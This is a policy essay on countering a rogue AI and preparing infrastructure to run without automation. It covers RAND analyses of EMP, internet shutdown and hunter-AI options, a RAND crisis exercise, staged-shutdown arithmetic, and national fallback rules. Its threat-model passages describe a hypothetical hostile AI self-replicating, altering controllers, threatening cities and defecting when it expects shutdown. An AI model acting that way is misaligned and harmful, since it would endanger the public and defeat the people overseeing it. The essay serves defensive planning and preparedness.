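People may be unable to shut down AI without losing other systems too. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers an AI that has copied itself around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and threatens humanity or the US government. Vermeer examines three responses that the United States might try quickly and on its own, and finds none of them reliable: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue one.

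Nuclear weapons exploded in space produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage electronics. Nobody knows how much modern equipment the pulse would destroy, and finding out would require a real explosion. Vermeer estimates that each weapon would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 weapons, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

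An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would probably damage the power grid more than the AI's computers. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have comparable protection. Power lines are much more exposed because long wires pick up more energy. If the grid failed, data centres would lose their outside power, but so would waterworks and hospitals, and countries would compete for replacement transformers that already take up to four years to arrive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than people's ability to keep fighting it, and he doubts that this condition and the others could all be met.

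The internet has no central switch. Shutting it down through the systems that direct traffic would require control of most of the large networks, many of which are outside the United States. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's address directory are based in the United States, and the other three are in allied countries. If they shut it down, copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could do without it. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would involve more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and private and satellite links. Vermeer considers this impossible to do quickly enough to be useful.

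A partial shutdown could still slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. It would also interrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and some of the industrial systems that run essential services. Existing copies would survive, and people would have to find them without the internet. Even with nobody trying to stop them, Spain's control centres had trouble reaching their own crews during a blackout of less than a day.

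Specialised AI would do less damage to infrastructure than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and Vermeer thinks it relatively more likely to work. One version would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, though this would presumably slow down everyone else's work on those computers too. Another version would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to run on machines it had broken into.

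Both versions are speculative, and people could lose control of either. A tightly restricted AI might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and one with enough freedom to defeat it might be hard to stop afterwards. A built-in off switch could also be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to individual data centres, so his pessimism applies to a worldwide emergency in which the AI has already spread. If officials can identify specific targets, he expects local action to do less damage and carry less risk of retaliation. He also thinks countries could respond locally and quickly if they had planned together.

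### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports what people chose in a simulated crisis of this kind. RAND ran the exercise four times from spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts. All participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide and seizing factories.

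In every run, participants wanted to shut down selected machines and infrastructure, but they doubted that the United States could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, where they all were or how to disconnect them safely. The government would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and operated the machines. Participants wanted shutdown plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on residents, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

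Participants also struggled to choose a response before they knew who was behind the attack. They might need to prepare militarily against China if it was responsible, but they would need its help against a rogue AI. Some measures made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

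The exercise shows which options experienced people choose under pressure, but it could not test whether any would work. Each run took two hours, and RAND's team decided how the AI behaved. Vermeer also co-wrote the report on the exercise, so it is not independent support for the planned, local action he favors in his own paper.

### The case for a staged shutdown

Nobody in the exercise tried out a detailed plan for a staged shutdown, but the arithmetic of repair crews gives a good reason for one. Suppose that 100 waterworks depend on AI, that a crew needs h days to convert one to manual operation, that there are k crews, and that each city has E days of stored water. If officials switch off the AI everywhere at once, the crews can save about

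kE / h

waterworks before the water runs out. With ten crews, two days per conversion and six days of water, they save 30, and 70 cities run dry. If officials instead switch off the AI at each waterworks only when a crew arrives, no city goes without its normal supply for more than two days. The whole job takes 20 days in either case.

A staged shutdown can also begin where it does the least harm. Officials could start with AI that only advises staff, or with plants that have working conventional controllers, and end with the services that would run out of supplies before people could replace the AI. Each stage would reveal unrecorded dependencies, like the one Texas utilities exposed when they cut power to the gas industry. If the alarm proved false, officials could stop after the first stage, having done little damage. A small first step has a small D in the earlier inequality, so officials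 can justify it on much weaker evidence than a general shutdown would require.

The drawback is that for up to 20 days, an AI that people believe to be dangerous would still be running some of the waterworks. This may be acceptable if the AI is merely faulty, but a hostile one could use those days to copy itself, alter controllers or threaten the cities that still depend on it.

A staged shutdown could provoke the coordinated defection that Christiano described. In the first version of the earlier example, an AI system would defect only if it thought a takeover was more than two-thirds likely to succeed. If it expects people to switch it off next week, it gains nothing by continuing to cooperate, so a one-third chance of success is enough for it to defect.

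Officials could reduce this danger by acting faster on some systems than on others. They could immediately isolate the data centres they suspect and disable the machines that can do the most physical harm and that people can most easily do without, such as delivery drones. They would then replace the AI in essential services one site at a time, with staff watching its commands until it was replaced. This would work only if the crews, manual controls and clean copies of software existed before the crisis, and it would work best against an AI that had not spread far.

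The off switches would also have to work during a network failure. Some participants in the RAND exercise wanted switches physically built into the machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent to its software. Smith and colleagues add that others worried about security and civil rights if many networked products had such switches. A switch that works only on site is harder to misuse remotely, but someone has to travel to every machine to use it.

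## Rules that require operators to work without automation

A staged shutdown of AI depends on preparations that operators have to make years in advance. Several governments now ask or require the operators of essential services to make these preparations. Officials mostly had hostile states and blackouts in mind, but much of this preparation would also help after an AI failure.

### CI Fortify

The most demanding programme is CI (critical infrastructure) Fortify, which began with *CI Fortify* (2025), a short guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The guide encourages operators to be able to deliver critical services for three months with their vital operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment) cut off from the internet and all other networks. It also encourages them to be able to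 rebuild those systems completely, using spare equipment and tested offline copies of the software and settings, one of which Maersk had in 2017 only by luck.

ASD set the isolation period at three months to force companies to plan. Heidi Hutchison, an ASD official, said in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that a utility could manage without its billing system for a week or two, but would need a real alternative for three months. The guide warns that isolation will break business processes, because people will have to take over most of the tasks in which software now passes data between the isolated network and other networks.

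The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released its own version on 5 May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable, and that intruders will already have some access to their control networks. Operators should agree on a minimum service for critical customers, such as military bases, be ready to provide it in isolation for "weeks to months", and practise replacing ruined equipment and switching to manual operation. The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, named AI as a primary concern behind the programme.

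On 28 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published more detailed advice with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. It includes a five-stage plan for an imaginary electricity company. The company first blocks staff access to the control systems from home, then from elsewhere on its premises. Next it cuts the links between its office and control networks, then the less important links to other utilities' control systems, and finally every remaining connection. Managers decide in advance what triggers each stage.

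Control systems often depend on the office network in ways that nobody has noticed. They may take the time from its clock or check passwords against its user directory. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because a test of only some may miss such a dependency. For example, two plants might each use the office clock and fall back on each other's clocks if it fails. Either plant would pass a test on its own, but both would lose the time if the company isolated them together.

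An isolated waterworks still runs on its own controllers, so CI Fortify mostly prepares operators to work without networks and suppliers. That would help if an AI service in a distant data centre failed, but much less if the faulty software or hostile AI were inside the isolated network. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, made a similar point about human intruders in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Against a threat already inside, operators would have to rely on rebuilding and manual operation, which the programme covers in much less detail than isolation.

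### Voluntary advice and its cost

CI Fortify is voluntary. ASD has no enforcement powers, and Hutchison said Australia's Department of Home Affairs would decide whether any of the guidance becomes mandatory. CISA cannot compel American operators to follow it either. However, *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that regulators, insurers and courts may hold companies to it after a failure.

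Operators would bear most of the cost. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said in CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) that CISA's plan needs "a ton of resources on hot standby" and that many companies won't pay for them. He also thought the advice largely repeated continuity planning that companies should have done long ago. Companies that neglected this planning are unlikely to volunteer for a more expensive version.

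Public money is scarce. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* mentions a $2.5 million grant programme in New York for cybersecurity at smaller water utilities. If 250 utilities shared it equally, each would get $10,000, which might pay for offline backups and a drill but probably not for new valves.

James Winebrenner, head of the network security company Elisity, told CSO Online that most operators can't list the outside companies they depend on. He sells products for this problem, but his claim is supported by evidence from Texas, where utilities had left most gas facilities off their lists of critical customers. Contracts can also prevent isolation, or even a rehearsal of it, by requiring software to stay connected to a server. TechInformed reports that CISA has asked suppliers to look for such licence terms.

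A company could pass an isolation test and still run out of supplies in a crisis. Operating for three months without a network connection is much easier if chlorine deliveries continue every fortnight. ASD expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals and repair specialists in a crisis. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, warns in *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025) that many contingency plans cover isolated events instead of sustained outages or shortages.

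### Binding standards for restarting a grid

By law, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public corporation that runs Britain's electricity system, must meet a standard for recovering from a national blackout by 31 December 2026. It must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours and all demand within five days. Spain recovered faster in 2025, reconnecting nearly everyone in under 19 hours, but it could draw power from neighbouring grids that were still running. The British plan begins with contracted plants that can start without power from the grid.

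These plants need backup supplies that last until operators call on them. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, puts the share of contracted generating capacity with confirmed 72-hour resilience at 83 percent by the deadline. Since full restoration may take 120 hours, a plant still waiting on the fourth day could have run out of battery power or diesel. Operators would presumably call on most power stations well before they reconnect the last customers, but how long before depends on whether the early stages go to plan.

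NESO can't black out the country to test whether it meets the standard, so it relies on probabilistic models, exercises and tests of individual plants. When it published the draft, it had completed 13 assessments and scheduled four more. The assessments included re-energising dead lines and transformers. NESO also asked companies how they would coordinate a restart if telephones worked only for a short time.

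The European Union's emergency and restoration code, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), is also binding, but it prescribes tests instead of a recovery time. The test intervals below come from that regulation.

| What companies must test | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Communication systems | Every year |
| Power supplies for main and backup control rooms | Every year |
| Moving from the main control room to the backup | Every year |
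| Plants that provide black starts | Every three years |
| Backup power for communication systems | Every five years |
| Backup power at substations essential to a restart | Every five years |
| The restoration plan, by computer simulation | Every five years |
| Parts of the restoration plan, in live operation | When the grid operator thinks it necessary |

The failure of several Spanish black-start plants in April 2025, when the three-year rule was in force, suggests that these tests can miss important faults. Some of the plants may have fallen outside the rule, which covers only plants that formally provide a black-start service. Others may have passed a test that was easier than the real restart, because the code requires companies to minimise the effect of tests on customers.

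### Laws on taking control back from AI

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) mainly limits the state's power to restrict private use of computers, but the bill as introduced also required a manual fallback for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Anyone using such AI would have had to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback every year. Legislators replaced these requirements before passing the bill. The enacted law requires a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company may include manual operation in its policy, but the law doesn't require it.

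California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to developers of the largest AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The shutdown would have covered training and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' models.

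The bill would have required developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. But a developer can't know whether every waterworks that uses its model has staff who can run the pumps without it, and the bill did not require the waterworks to find out. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, has no shutdown requirement.

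In his RAND paper, Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual modes and have alternative communications in case the AI becomes untrustworthy. He also recommends that data centres be able to stop one customer's AI without turning off everyone else's. He notes that this is technically difficult, because one misbehaving system is hard to pick out among the others in the building.

### Testing a fallback

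A written plan may state that staff will "revert to manual" even if nobody on the night shift has ever done it. To find out whether staff can do it, managers have to turn off the automation and measure how long they take to stabilize the plant, how many mistakes they make and how much the plant then produces. Managers also need to decide in advance who may order the switch to manual operation and what signs justify it. Otherwise, an operator who distrusts the AI may wait for permission from someone who can't see the plant.

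A two-hour drill with the most experienced crew won't reveal that the paper forms run out on the second day, or that the plant needs three trained shifts and has only one. A plant can start on a simulator, move to one piece of equipment and build up to a full day with its ordinary staff. It can also bring the AI back in stages, at first only to give advice, while staff compare its choices with their own.

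Fallbacks also break between tests. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year, and operators find and repair them only at a test every T years, the fallback is unusable for roughly a fraction

λT / 2

of the time, as long as λT is small. With one fault every ten years on average, a plant tested every three years would be unable to do its job about 15 percent of the time. Yearly tests would reduce this to about 5 percent.

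Few results from full-scale drills seem to be public. CISA has begun assessing how well American operators could work in isolation, but Andersen would not say how many assessments it had done or where. In February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the Russian-controlled grid, kept their own frequency stable for just over a day, and then joined the continental European grid. Lithuania had rehearsed operating in isolation on its own in April 2023. The Baltic example is encouraging because it shows that whole countries can deliberately isolate a grid without a blackout, given years of preparation. But their control systems worked throughout, so it is not evidence that they could run the grid by hand. Ukraine's crews did work by hand in 2015, though they were improvising during an attack.

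### Why competition discourages fallback

A company that pays for a fallback gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that a fallback costs F a year, that the automation has a probability p of failing in any year, and that the fallback would then save the company L and everyone else S. The company gains from keeping it only if

pL > F,

while society as a whole gains if

p(L + S) > F.

Suppose a waterworks spends $1 million a year on a manual fallback, and its automation has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. If the fallback would save the company $20 million and the city $300 million in a failure, its expected value is $200,000 a year to the company and $3.2 million a year to the two combined. A company that counts only its own savings will drop the fallback because it costs more than the company expects to save.

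The private benefit of a fallback shrinks further when a company depends on others that may not have a working one. Jackson recalls a concern, from the years after the September 2001 terrorist attacks, that firms would hesitate to protect themselves if failures could still reach them through less protected firms. If losing any one of ten suppliers would stop the waterworks, and each supplier independently has an 80 percent chance of a working fallback, all ten will keep going only about 11 percent of the time. The waterworks' own fallback is then worth about $21,000 a year to it.

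Jackson nevertheless argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. In his illustration, a firm or country that adopts advanced AI late, but loses 5 percent less to AI accidents, eventually overtakes the one that adopted it first. If AI brings each of them b a year, accidents cost the leader c, and the follower starts d years late, the follower catches up after

d(b − 0.95c) / (0.05c)

years. With b = 100, c = 90 and a delay of two years, this takes about six and a half years. If accidents cost only 10, it takes 362. The argument is therefore persuasive only if AI accidents consume most of what AI earns, and a manager who has not yet had a serious accident has little reason to believe that.

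A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the problem, because no company loses business by obeying it. When the UK government consulted on its restoration standard, all respondents supported the idea, provided that the standard put no individual party at a commercial disadvantage. Such a rule works best for grids and waterworks, whose customers can't switch to a foreign supplier. An aluminium smelter that sells on the world market would still have to compete with smelters in countries without the rule.
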